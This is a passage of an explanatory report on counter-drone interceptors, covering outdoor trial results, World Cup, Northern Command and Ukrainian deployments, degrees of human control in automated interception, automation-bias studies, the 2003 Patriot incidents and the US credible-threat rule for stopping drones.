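The headline result is that 92.2 per cent of camera readings in one 104-second flight contained a valid detection of the target. Yousuf and colleagues deliberately gave no success rate for blocking the target, because the outcome depended on the pilot and on safety interventions. Their result on false detections is more useful, because one false detection can send an interceptor after the wrong object. In a separate test on 1,827 images, the basic software wrongly detected a drone 30 times. A filter that rejected low-confidence detections far from the target's last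 position removed all 30 and lost only one true detection. But the test took place indoors, with one type of target that the software had been trained on.

### Outdoor trials

Zheng and colleagues report one of the few capture rates from outdoor tests. Three drones with cameras and net guns surrounded a consumer drone flying in a circle and caught it in 11 of 17 attempts, or 65 per cent. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 83 per cent. The target flew a predictable path at only 4 m/s (9 mph), far slower than the drones in the earlier timing examples. Each interceptor shared its position so that the software could ignore any detection that matched a partner rather than the target.

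Van Hamersveld and colleagues flew faster, fixed-wing aircraft. At first, software inserted imaginary targets into the real aircraft's camera data, so the team could test the steering without risking a collision or having to solve the difficult problem of detecting a real drone.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Imaginary, stationary | Flew through it in 5 of 6 attempts |
| Imaginary, moving at 8 m/s | Came within 3 m in 4 of 8; missed in 2; steered away in 2 |
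| Real drone, flying at about 15 m/s | Counted as intercepted in 3 of 6 |

In the tests with a real drone, a pilot aimed the interceptor, checked that the camera had detected the target, and switched on the network. Both aircraft had pilots, who took over at the last moment to prevent a crash. In video stills from the three successful runs, the interceptor was 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres from the target. It probably came closer after those stills, but no run clearly met the three-metre standard from the earlier tests. Van Hamersveld and colleagues had trained more than 120 versions of the network and reported results only for the one that worked in flight.

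One of the failures is particularly relevant to policing because a person checked the picture and approved the pursuit without catching the mistake. The software had detected a bird or another aircraft, and the operators switched on the network because they believed it was the target drone. The interceptor set off after the wrong object and kept flying normally even after the detection faded.

Other outdoor tests have reached higher speeds or longer ranges, though under different conditions. In *ISB-NMPC* (2026), a 1.3 kg camera-guided interceptor reached 17 m/s while approaching a nearly stationary target. In another test, it pursued a target towed by a second drone at about 5 m/s. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) reports interceptions of unpredictable targets at up to 138 metres. To stop an intruder 300 metres away, a site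 would still need a ground sensor to guide such an interceptor for most of the flight.

The US military runs larger trials but publishes less about them. US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, held its Falcon Peak 26.2 exercise in Arizona in September 2026, with one part devoted to interceptor drones. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at least 20 companies took part and that there were between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept a drone. A photograph of a pile of wrecked drone parts shows that some attempts worked, but Vincent gives no success rate. The companies had to connect their equipment to Lattice, the defence company Anduril's command software, so the exercise also tested how well different makers' sensors and interceptors worked together.

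### The net carrier chosen for the World Cup

Fortem's DroneHunter F700 is a net-carrying interceptor. The Department of Homeland Security placed a multimillion-dollar order for the World Cup, covering venues in 11 states, according to Flying's *DHS Orders Drone-Catching Nets for 2026 World Cup*. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force bought two more in January 2026. Roaten reports in *New C-UAS task force makes first acquisition* that the system is meant for the two smallest classes of military drone.

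The task force's announcement, *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase*, is the best official account of how the system works. In it, Scher (2026) writes that the F700 uses AI and radar to detect and track small drones before catching them, but does not say who or what orders the capture. The announcement therefore establishes that software does the tracking, but not that the system intercepts drones autonomously. At Levi's Stadium, an operator stood by with an interceptor, so launching it seems to have been a person's decision.

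Janes (2026) describes a military demonstration at a stadium in Morocco, in which a small drone crossed the pitch and flew straight into the "automated net projectile" of a waiting F700 interceptor. An automated net launcher can still require a person's approval before it fires. The demonstration was staged and the target flew to the interceptor, so it is weak evidence of how well the F700 chases a drone that doesn't fly towards it.

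The count of seized drones that CSIS reports from the World Cup does not separate drones caught in nets from those that officers took from pilots on the ground or landed electronically.

### Northern Command's ramming interceptor

Northern Command keeps its interceptors in "fly-away kits", which a team can take to a military base within 24 hours. Anduril makes the kits, which combine radar, infrared sensors and jamming equipment with an interceptor called Anvil that rams its target. General Gregory Guillot, who leads the command, acknowledged that the teams would arrive too late to stop a surprise attack. They are meant to respond to repeated incursions, according to The War Zone's *New Quick Reaction Force Will Counter Military Base Drone Incursions*.

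During a demonstration in Florida, Jason Mayes, the command's deputy test director, told The War Zone how the Anvil intercepts a drone. Nobody steers the interceptor by hand. It launches, climbs to a waiting point, locates the target and starts pursuing it. Once it is close enough, it sends the operators a list of available commands, and "the operator will decide what they want to be able to do".

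Mayes called this a "human on the loop", a term that usually means the system will strike unless a supervisor stops it. But Mayes described the Anvil as waiting for an order, which is normally called a "human in the loop". Mayes did not say what it does if no order arrives, so it is unclear which term is right. The target in the demonstration was hovering, which gave the operator far more time than a fast-approaching target would.

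The kit has been tested and used in real operations, but official figures combine the Anvil's results with those of the other equipment. In October 2025 an 11-person team took the kit to Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota for a week-long exercise. Ingle (2025) reports in *USNORTHCOM counter-small UAS fly-away kit attains operational certification* that the team, most of whom had no background in counter-drone work, engaged more than 100 targets and was certified as an operational team. "Engaged" covers electronic methods as well as ramming, and Ingle does not say how many engagements failed.

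In February 2026 a team used a kit against real intruders at an undisclosed base. Guillot told the Senate that it had "successfully detected and defeated" small drones there, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. Northern Command says it thwarted a drone threat* (2026). The command did not reveal how many drones there were, whose they were or what stopped them. Army Times (2026) calls the Anvil "self-guided", which fits Mayes's account of the pursuit, but the word refers to steering and doesn't specify who chooses the target. There is no public evidence that the Anvil has rammed a drone over the United States outside a test or exercise.

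### Interceptors in Ukraine

Ukraine uses interceptors far more often, but against a different kind of target, Russia's Shahed-type drones, which carry large explosive charges and can exceed 250 km/h. Ukrainian interceptors typically carry explosives too and are destroyed in the attack, so they are unsuitable for use above a stadium.

Faster Russian drones have increased the pressure to automate. The newer jet-powered versions can leave mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). That interceptor, the Sting S, had shot down its first jet-powered drones by September 2026. A month earlier, Ukraine's defence minister had named four potential interceptors for such targets after field tests, according to NV's *Khmara* (2026).

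In June 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced that interceptors were already shooting down Shahed drones autonomously. UNN's *Перехватчики нового поколения* (2026) ("New-generation interceptors") reports that a company in Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, had automated 95 per cent of the interception process and tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region. The process runs from the interceptor's launch to the target's destruction, according to 24 Kanal's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026) ("Ukrainian interceptor drones already shoot down Shaheds autonomously").

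The 95 per cent figure measures how much of the work software does, not who decides to attack. Two systems with the same figure could therefore have very different degrees of human control. In one, a person might approve the target, which takes a moment and could easily fall within the remaining 5 per cent. The other might automate that approval and leave people to load and maintain the aircraft.

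Ukraine's published shoot-down rates cover air defence as a whole, so they don't establish how well interceptor drones work. The overall rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). For jet-powered Shaheds, the air force reported a record 84 per cent in September, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), but that figure includes drones that Ukrainian forces jammed. A police force could not use either rate to predict how often a single interceptor would catch a single drone.

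## What human control means when seconds count

An interception involves several decisions, which people and software can divide in many ways. To judge how much control people really have, it helps to list the decisions, see whether a person or software makes each one, and check whether the people have enough time and information to make theirs.

### Five decisions in one interception

Every interception raises five questions:

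1. What is the object? It may be a drone, a bird, a police aircraft or a false reading.
2. Is it a threat? The drone may belong to a hobbyist, a film crew or an attacker.
3. Which response fits? The crew can look for the pilot, take over the radio link, send an interceptor drone or do nothing.
4. When should the response begin? Waiting may bring better information, but it uses up the decision window.
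5. Should the crew break off? The drone may turn away, or the interceptor may follow the wrong object.

Sensors can often identify an object, but judging whether it is a threat also takes information from other sources, such as whether someone has permission to fly there or whether the police have heard of a plot. Choosing the right response requires knowing who is below the object.

People can make some of these decisions before any drone appears. If a commander rules out ramming above the stands, the operator has one fewer option to weigh during the match. When to break off is harder to decide in advance because it depends on what happens after launch, but a commander can still set rules, such as recalling any interceptor that loses its target.

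### Four degrees of human control

With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each interception. With a human on the loop, it intercepts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. Under advance authorisation, a person permits interceptions in a particular place and period, and software applies that permission to individual drones. Under full autonomy, software makes all five decisions, and nobody approves the target, supervises the interception or limits where and when it can happen.

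| Decision | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Advance authorisation | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Software proposes, person checks | Software, unless the person objects | Software | Software |
| Is it a threat? | Person | Software, unless the person objects | Person, beforehand, for every drone covered | Software |
| Which response? | Person | Software, unless the person objects | Person, beforehand | Software |
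| When to act? | Person | Software, unless the person objects | Software, within the set period | Software |
| Break off? | Person or software | Person or software | Software, or a person if one is watching | Software |

In autonomous interception, software decides to stop a drone without human approval for that target. Only a human in the loop rules this out. Systems can also mix these arrangements. For example, a commander might authorise interceptions for an evening while an officer supervises them.

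The difference between having a person "in" and "on" the loop matters most when the person is too slow. Suppose an officer needs 12 seconds to judge a drone but has only 10. If the officer is in the loop, the system waits for approval and the drone gets through, which is fine if it belongs to a hobbyist but disastrous if it carries explosives. If the officer is on the loop, the system attacks two seconds before the officer has reached a view. In both cases, the system's default determines the outcome. US police have less choice about that default because a certified operator must give the command to stop a drone.

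### Applying the definitions

An officer who has three seconds to approve a target that software has labelled hostile is formally a human in the loop, but how much the officer decides depends on what happened beforehand. Three seconds is plenty of time for a final order if the officer has already followed the drone on camera for a minute. If the label and the approval button appear together, the officer may spot an obvious mistake, such as a bird in the picture, but can't work out whether a drone is dangerous. The officer then relies on the software's classification of the drone as a threat and contributes little of the human judgement that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, calls for.

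After launch, an interceptor might also lock on to a different drone from the one the officer approved as a target. Unless the system requires new approval, this becomes an autonomous interception that nobody intended. To keep a human in the loop, approval has to apply to one particular track and lapse if the interceptor switches to another. The officer could still call off the attack, but may notice the switch too late. In the earlier ramming example, the order to break off had to come at least 1.8 seconds before impact.

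A commander who orders software to stop every drone in a closed zone during a two-hour period is giving advance authorisation. The commander has decided that any drone there counts as a threat, so the software only has to establish that an object is a drone and is inside the zone. This is a real human decision, perhaps the result of days of thought, but it is about a rule and is made without seeing any of the drones. The rule works well if the zone really is closed, but badly if a police or ambulance drone enters it after an accident, so someone needs to be able to suspend the order during the two hours. If officers carry out the same order but approve each interception themselves, a human is still in the loop.

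Software that lands a drone by radio takeover without human approval is harder to classify, because its status depends on how it was activated and whether anyone supervises it. If nobody has limited it to a particular place and period, and nobody supervises it, it is fully autonomous. Adding a supervisor would nominally put a human on the loop, but Sentrycs says its takeover usually takes less than three seconds, which leaves almost no time to object. A safe landing is easier to put right than a crash, which may justify lighter supervision, but the software still makes the decision.

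### How long a judgement takes

Controlled experiments with counter-drone crews are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from similar tasks. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan asked volunteers to label objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. Clicking an object brought up details such as its speed, altitude and origin, which the volunteers checked against a decision chart. In preliminary tests, each decision took 9 to 15 seconds on average.

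In the main experiment, volunteers had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and accuracy fell as the number rose. A simple model assumes that people spend 12 seconds on each object, so they finish at most ten and the computer guesses the rest. Its results were within ten percentage points of those measured. Someone who followed the chart perfectly would correctly label 87 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly label about 5 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. With 15 objects, the model puts these rates at about 75 and 20 per cent. Most of that decline comes from objects people never reached rather than poorer judgement of those they did.

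At 12 seconds per drone, an officer would need two minutes to judge ten drones, compared with 80 seconds in the earlier examples. The officer would also miss the ten-second window for even one fast drone. Trained officers may be quicker than these volunteers, who had only three practice rounds. But Kaza and colleagues discarded the results of ten of the 28 participants for completing less than 55 per cent of their tasks, so the figures leave out the slowest people. The volunteers also had a chart to follow, but a police officer cannot work out a drone pilot's intentions from a chart.

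Display design can save some of this time. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) draw on trials of several manufacturers' equipment and warn that operators may have only "a few tens of seconds" to detect, classify, escalate and respond. They recommend putting the latest camera picture, the drone's recent path and its radio identity in one panel, and letting the operator point a camera at a drone with a single action. They also want the display to show how old and how uncertain the data are, so that an operator doesn't act on an outdated track.

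These recommendations come from experience in trials, not from a controlled experiment, so they don't establish how many seconds each feature saves. But they address a real problem, because an officer with three seconds to give approval can check a label only if the evidence for it is already on the screen.

### Accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without checking it. An officer might approve an interception because the software has wrongly labelled a drone hostile, or overlook a dangerous drone because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Either tendency can prevent a human in the loop from making an interception safer.

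In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 people recruited online. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw a facial-recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

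| | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone, all time limits | 65.3% |
| People with the system, 2 seconds | 77.6% |
| People with the system, 5 seconds | 79.3% |
| People with the system, 10 seconds | 79.8% |
| System alone | 92.3% |

The system helped people most when they had the least time. But they would have done better still by always accepting its answer, because they overruled it too often when it was right. When the system was wrong about a pair, seeing its answer reduced people's accuracy by 31 per cent after ten seconds' viewing and by 44 per cent after two. The difference between the time limits was not statistically significant, but the experiment included only two system errors per time limit and could easily have missed a real effect. People who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who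 had felt sure.

If software reliably outperforms people at recognising drones, adding a hurried human check could cause more mistakes and make the system less safe. This argument against human checks is much weaker for judging threats. Developers can measure how often face-matching software is right, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. They have no comparable way to score software's judgement of a pilot's intentions.

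Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

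When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check its advice against the picture, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores. However, the cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice, while the public had scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, so the comparison doesn't prove that training made the difference. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that crews should know how thoroughly their software has been tested.

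Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people who kept their first answer when the AI agreed with it. About four-ninths of the cadets' 1,180 easier rounds, or 524, should have included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have excluded many cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

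A larger military study did find algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, but explanations reduced that distrust. A police officer deciding whether to bring down a drone over a crowd would have similar worries about bystanders, and might hesitate even when the software is right.

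Research on other tasks is just as mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites one study in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely on it less. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the advice. An experienced counter-drone officer may therefore be less prone to the bias than most experiments imply.

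However, in both Hua et al.'s and Kahn et al.'s experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's. A counter-drone display may show the software's label from the start, so the officer never forms an independent view. Asking for the officer's view first could help, but it would take seconds. Neither experiment tested whether people notice a threat that the software has missed altogether.

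### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Early in the Iraq war, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In both cases the operators had time to stop the attack but believed what the system showed them.

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

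Software had classified the object as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence. That left the crew to decide when to fire, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The classification criteria were also far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

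A minute is longer than many counter-drone crews will get, but the Patriot crew had few ways to check the label. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the two men on board. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. More time would have helped mainly because the Tornado's movements would have exposed the mistake.

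Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how crews at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hearing one another's reports made them more confident, although none of them had independent evidence, and the command centre ordered the launch. A police force that requires a second officer's approval could make the same mistake if both officers rely on the same radar label. A camera picture or a call to someone who knows about approved flights would be a better check.

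The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq, where crews engaged nine enemy missiles while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 missions. The board called for more operator involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. It also judged that eight of the nine engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, so the automation performed well against the threat it was built for.

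Crews can also do harm by rejecting accurate information from their equipment. Kahn and colleagues note that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Telling operators to trust software less would not have prevented that disaster.

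A more recent case shows how quickly the chance to break off an engagement can pass. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another aircraft. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw the danger too late to prevent the disaster.

### Software that ranks drones

After training the program that ranks incoming drones by urgency, Palmas tested it in 500 simulated attacks. In each, 50 drones headed for an area with three protected zones and four defensive weapons, and the program chose each weapon's target. Average damage was 41 per cent of the worst possible total, compared with 52 per cent for a conventional program that ranked drones by explosive power, distance and the value of the zones they threatened.

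Palmas describes the program as an aid whose recommendations a person can approve or change, but the tests did not include one. Flying straight, the fastest drones could have reached the most valuable zone in about five seconds and the slowest in about 16. An officer who spent eight seconds on each of 50 drones would need nearly seven minutes. In such an attack, the officer could at most approve a response to the whole group and let software choose the order, which is closer to advance authorisation than to approving each target.

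The results also have little bearing on policing, because every simulated drone was hostile. The program never had to recognise a hobbyist's drone and was not penalised for stopping a harmless one. It also received an estimate of each drone's explosive power, which was correct for 70 per cent of the drones carrying the most powerful explosives. Police sensors may provide no such estimate.

Kaza and colleagues tested a different kind of aid, which chooses the cases that most need a person's attention. In their second experiment, software examined 30 objects at a time, referred some to a volunteer and labelled the rest itself. It chose the objects for which this figure was highest:

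> benefit of asking = expected cost of the software's errors − expected cost of the person's errors

Kaza and colleagues set the penalty for missing a hostile object at 12 and the penalty for wrongly labelling a harmless one at 8. Suppose the software gives an object a 40 per cent chance of being hostile. Its expected penalty is 4.8 whichever label it chooses (0.4 × 12 or 0.6 × 8). A person who follows the chart perfectly misses 13 per cent of hostile objects and mislabels 4.6 per cent of harmless ones, so their expected penalty is about 0.8 and it is better to ask them. If the chance of hostility is only 2 per cent, the software's expected penalty is 0.24 and the person's is about 0.39, so the software should decide. The full method also allows for people becoming less accurate as their workload grows.

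With 14 volunteers, this method led to significantly less serious errors than referring seven objects chosen at random. It gives people the cases where their judgement helps most but leaves most decisions to the software. The volunteers usually saw nine or fewer of the 30 objects. If a police system attacked every object its software labelled hostile without referring it to an officer, many interceptions would be autonomous even with an officer on duty. A force could avoid this by letting the software dismiss objects but requiring an officer to approve every interception. The remaining danger would be that the software dismissed a hostile object as harmless.

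People also choose the penalties of 12 for a missed threat and 8 for a false alarm, but they do so before the attack. With these numbers, a missed threat counts as one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, whatever is below the drone. A police force might want quite different numbers for a packed stadium and an empty car park, and a senior officer, not the software's supplier, should choose them.

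Officers can disagree with a recommendation only if they can see the alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI-based sorting can narrow a commander's options before the commander realises there is a choice. In ordinary automation bias, the commander at least sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Doroftei and colleagues recommend grouping low-priority drones on the screen and offering a "focus mode" that concentrates on a single important one. An officer using that mode could judge the selected drone faster, but would be less likely to notice a more dangerous one further down the list.

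## Telling a hostile drone from a harmless one

Before stopping a flying object, an officer or a program needs to know whether it is a drone, whose it is and what its pilot intends. Sensors can often show that an object is a drone. Finding out whose it is requires a radio identity, a list of approved flights or a call to another agency. No sensor measures intent, so someone has to infer it from how the drone and its pilot behave and from whatever else the police know.

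### Is it a drone?

Small drones are about the size of birds and return only a weak radar echo. *μDopplerTag* (Yerushalimov and Vovchuk, 2026) explains that software needs a fairly strong signal to tell drones from birds, which increases the risk of false alarms. Field tests by the Department of Homeland Security also showed that products differ a great deal.

Cameras have similar trouble at a distance, where a bird or a drone may fill only a few pixels. *SimD3* (2026), a collection of computer-generated images for training detection software, includes birds at various distances and heights because real systems often confuse them with drones at long range or in poor visibility. *UAV-DETR* (2026) describes a camera-based detector that usually separates the two but still mistakes some birds for drones, typically when the bird has a drone-like shape and is close to a real drone, especially in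 low-resolution images. The detector also misses some small drones against a detailed background of city buildings, which is the view from many stadiums.

Microphones may help with the separate problem of telling one drone from several. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) proposes software that does this by sound, though wind makes acoustic systems less reliable.

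*BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a system that protects birds of prey by using cameras to detect them near wind turbines. On test images, the software was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It mistook another object for a bird in 1.1 per cent of cases and failed to recognise a bird in 0.7 per cent. False alarms rose significantly when the test included pictures of paragliders, which were common because the site was near an airfield. A counter-drone system could have the same trouble with kites or balloons, so a police force should test it on the objects that are often in the air near the site.

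A crew can mistake a foil party balloon for a drone because its metal coating reflects radar. The balloon drifts with the wind and has no propellers, so a clear camera image or longer tracking should usually reveal the mistake. But if the crew has only ten seconds to decide, it may not get either.

### Whose drone is it?

A camera can show a drone's model, but Yerushalimov and Vovchuk point out that drones from the same manufacturer can look identical, so a police drone may look exactly like a hobbyist's.

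A radio identity is more useful. US rules require most drones to broadcast a serial number and position, a system known as Remote ID, and officers can check the number against a list of approved flights, as an operator at Levi's Stadium did. A match is good evidence that a drone has permission to be there. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the drone is hostile, because the pilot may not have known that permission was necessary, or a government agency may have launched it without telling anyone.

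Agencies can reduce these gaps by sharing information. In Kansas City, 17 federal, state and local agencies used the same live map of the airspace during the World Cup, according to The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026). The map helped them distinguish news helicopters, emergency drones and Amazon deliveries from hobbyists who had strayed into restricted airspace. The article relies largely on Airspace Link, the company that supplied the map, and gives no error rate. Still, software could not safely treat everything in a city's sky as an intruder, because many of the aircraft there are legitimate.

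### What does the pilot intend?

The most direct way to judge a pilot's intent is to find the pilot. According to Autonomy Global, agents at the Super Bowl used drones to look at suspected pilots and could quickly tell a hobbyist filming a sunset from someone studying the stadium's defences. But they were inferring intent from what they saw, and a careful attacker might look like a hobbyist.

The drone's movements are weaker evidence of the pilot's intent. Software can detect whether the drone is heading for the stands, circling or hovering, but people with very different motives may fly the same way. The pilot whose drone headed quickly towards Levi's Stadium wanted a video of the match, but an attacker might have taken the same route.

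Police need a standard they can apply without knowing the pilot's motive. US law partly addresses this by basing the standard on whether the drone poses a risk, which officers can sometimes judge without that knowledge.

### The definition of a credible threat

State and local officers in the United States may stop a drone only if it poses a credible threat, as defined in section 124.2 of the interim federal rule that has governed their use of this power since 1 July 2026. The rule appears in identical form in two departments' regulations, including the Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 124*.

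A threat is credible if a reasonable person with the operator's training, experience and knowledge at the time would conclude that the drone poses an "articulable risk", meaning one the operator can explain in specific terms. The risk must be to the safety or security of people, a facility or asset, a large public event, critical infrastructure or a prison.

The definition doesn't mention hostile intent, so a hobbyist whose drone is about to hit a police helicopter could pose a credible threat without meaning any harm.

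It lists six kinds of indicator that may support the conclusion:

- **Intelligence**, such as a police record or a warning about a plot.
- **Behaviour**, such as flying in restricted airspace, breaking other FAA flight rules, approaching a protected place, ignoring warnings or manoeuvring evasively.
- **Physical features**, such as an attachment or modification that suggests the drone could cause harm or deliver prohibited goods.
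- **Surveillance or interference**, where the law protects a place from surveillance or the drone disrupts its work.
- **Misuse of information**, where someone seems to be using the drone to obtain or disclose protected information.
- **A pattern of flights**, such as repeated unauthorised visits to the same location.

The list is not exhaustive. One indicator can be enough if it is strong evidence of a risk, but a pattern of earlier flights can never be enough by itself.

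Whether a drone counts as a credible threat depends on how much weight officers give each indicator. Flying in a stadium's no-fly zone without authorisation is one of the behavioural indicators, but it is weak evidence of danger on its own because so many people enter these zones by mistake. If officers had treated it as sufficient, they would have classed nearly all the hobbyists they encountered at the World Cup as credible threats. The case is much stronger if the drone also carries an unfamiliar object and speeds up towards the crowd after a warning.

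Before stopping a drone, officers must also have a present sign that this particular aircraft will pose a risk if nobody acts. They can't stop one merely because another drone carried drugs into the prison last week. But the sign doesn't have to establish the threat by itself. Section 124.3 gives the example of a new detection at the same location and at a time that fits an established pattern. At a prison where smugglers' drones arrive most nights, another drone at the usual hour might be enough. To detect drones or issue warnings, officers need only a reasonable basis to anticipate a risk.

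When officers judge whether a drone is a threat, they may not count activity that the First Amendment protects, including speech, reporting and peaceful assembly. They can still treat a drone as a threat if its flight path is dangerous, whatever its pilot's political message.

### Which indicators software could assess

The definition is written for a human operator, but software could supply some of the facts:

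| Indicator | What software could do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Match a drone's serial number to a police record | Whether the record is reliable and relevant |
| Restricted airspace or approach | Compare the drone's position and course with a map | Whether the pilot is lost, careless or hostile |
| Ignored warning | Register that the drone did not turn back | Whether the pilot received the warning |
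| Physical features | Flag an attached object on camera | What the object is |
| Surveillance or interference | Detect that the drone is hovering near a protected site | What it is recording and whether the law forbids it |
| Misuse of information | Little, from flight data alone | What the pilot has obtained and who will receive it |
| Pattern of flights | Count earlier flights at the same place and time | Whether this drone is part of the pattern |

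Software is best at measuring a drone's position, movement and repeated behaviour. Careless pilots also fly into restricted airspace and towards stadiums, so these measurements do little to distinguish them from attackers. Intelligence about a plot or a close look at the drone's cargo would be better evidence, but both are harder to interpret. *SimD3* includes images of drones carrying cargo, which could help software learn to recognise an attached object, but it would still be difficult to tell from a picture whether a box contained a spare battery or explosives.

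An officer could treat the software's assessment as one of the circumstances, but a bare score such as "87 per cent hostile" would not be enough to explain the risk. The display would be more useful if it showed that the drone entered the zone 20 seconds ago, is flying towards the stands and has something hanging underneath. The officer could then check each fact and decide what it meant.

The ban on counting protected activity could be hard to enforce in software that learns from past decisions. If officers had stopped drones more often near demonstrations, a program might learn to treat a demonstration as a warning sign. Developers would need to test for this, because the data would still show the location and the crowd even if the word "protest" were removed.

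### The laser shot near El Paso

Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 involved mistakes about what an object was and whose it was. In the first, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a counter-drone laser near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had agreed to lend CBP the laser. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues of CNN report in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace closure* that CBP staff operated it with defence personnel present.

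An official told NPR that US Customs and Border Protection believed it was shooting at a Mexican drug cartel's drone, but NPR reported that the object appeared to have been a foil party balloon (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026).

The FAA was concerned that the laser could endanger aircraft and planned to discuss it with the Pentagon on 20 February, but the Pentagon wanted to use it sooner. Late on 10 February, the FAA ordered the airspace within ten miles of El Paso's airport closed up to 18,000 feet for ten days. Muntean and colleagues' sources said the FAA did not tell the White House first. It lifted the order about eight hours later. The airport serves about 100 flights a day. El Paso's mayor said that medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

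Officials gave conflicting reasons for the closure. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government had responded to a cartel drone incursion. *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (Crellin, 2026) reported that government and airline officials instead blamed the FAA's concerns about the laser. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she had no information about drones at the border. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, told reporters that Duffy's explanation did not match what Congress had heard.

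Cartel drones crossing the border would not alone explain the unusual closure of El Paso airspace. A general told the Senate in 2024 that there were more than 1,000 incursions a month, and Muntean and colleagues note that these do not normally close the airspace. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the balloon or a second incident had prompted the order.

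The accounts also disagree about what the laser hit. NPR reported one balloon, while Muntean and colleagues' source said there were four. Newser, summarising CBS reporting, mentioned at least one balloon but also cited an official who said the government had disabled at least one cartel drone. The Associated Press, in *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), reported that the laser did not hit a target. Some of these accounts may describe different shots, and most rely on unnamed officials. The balloon is the most widely reported explanation, but the government has not published evidence that would settle the question.

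### The military shoots down a government drone

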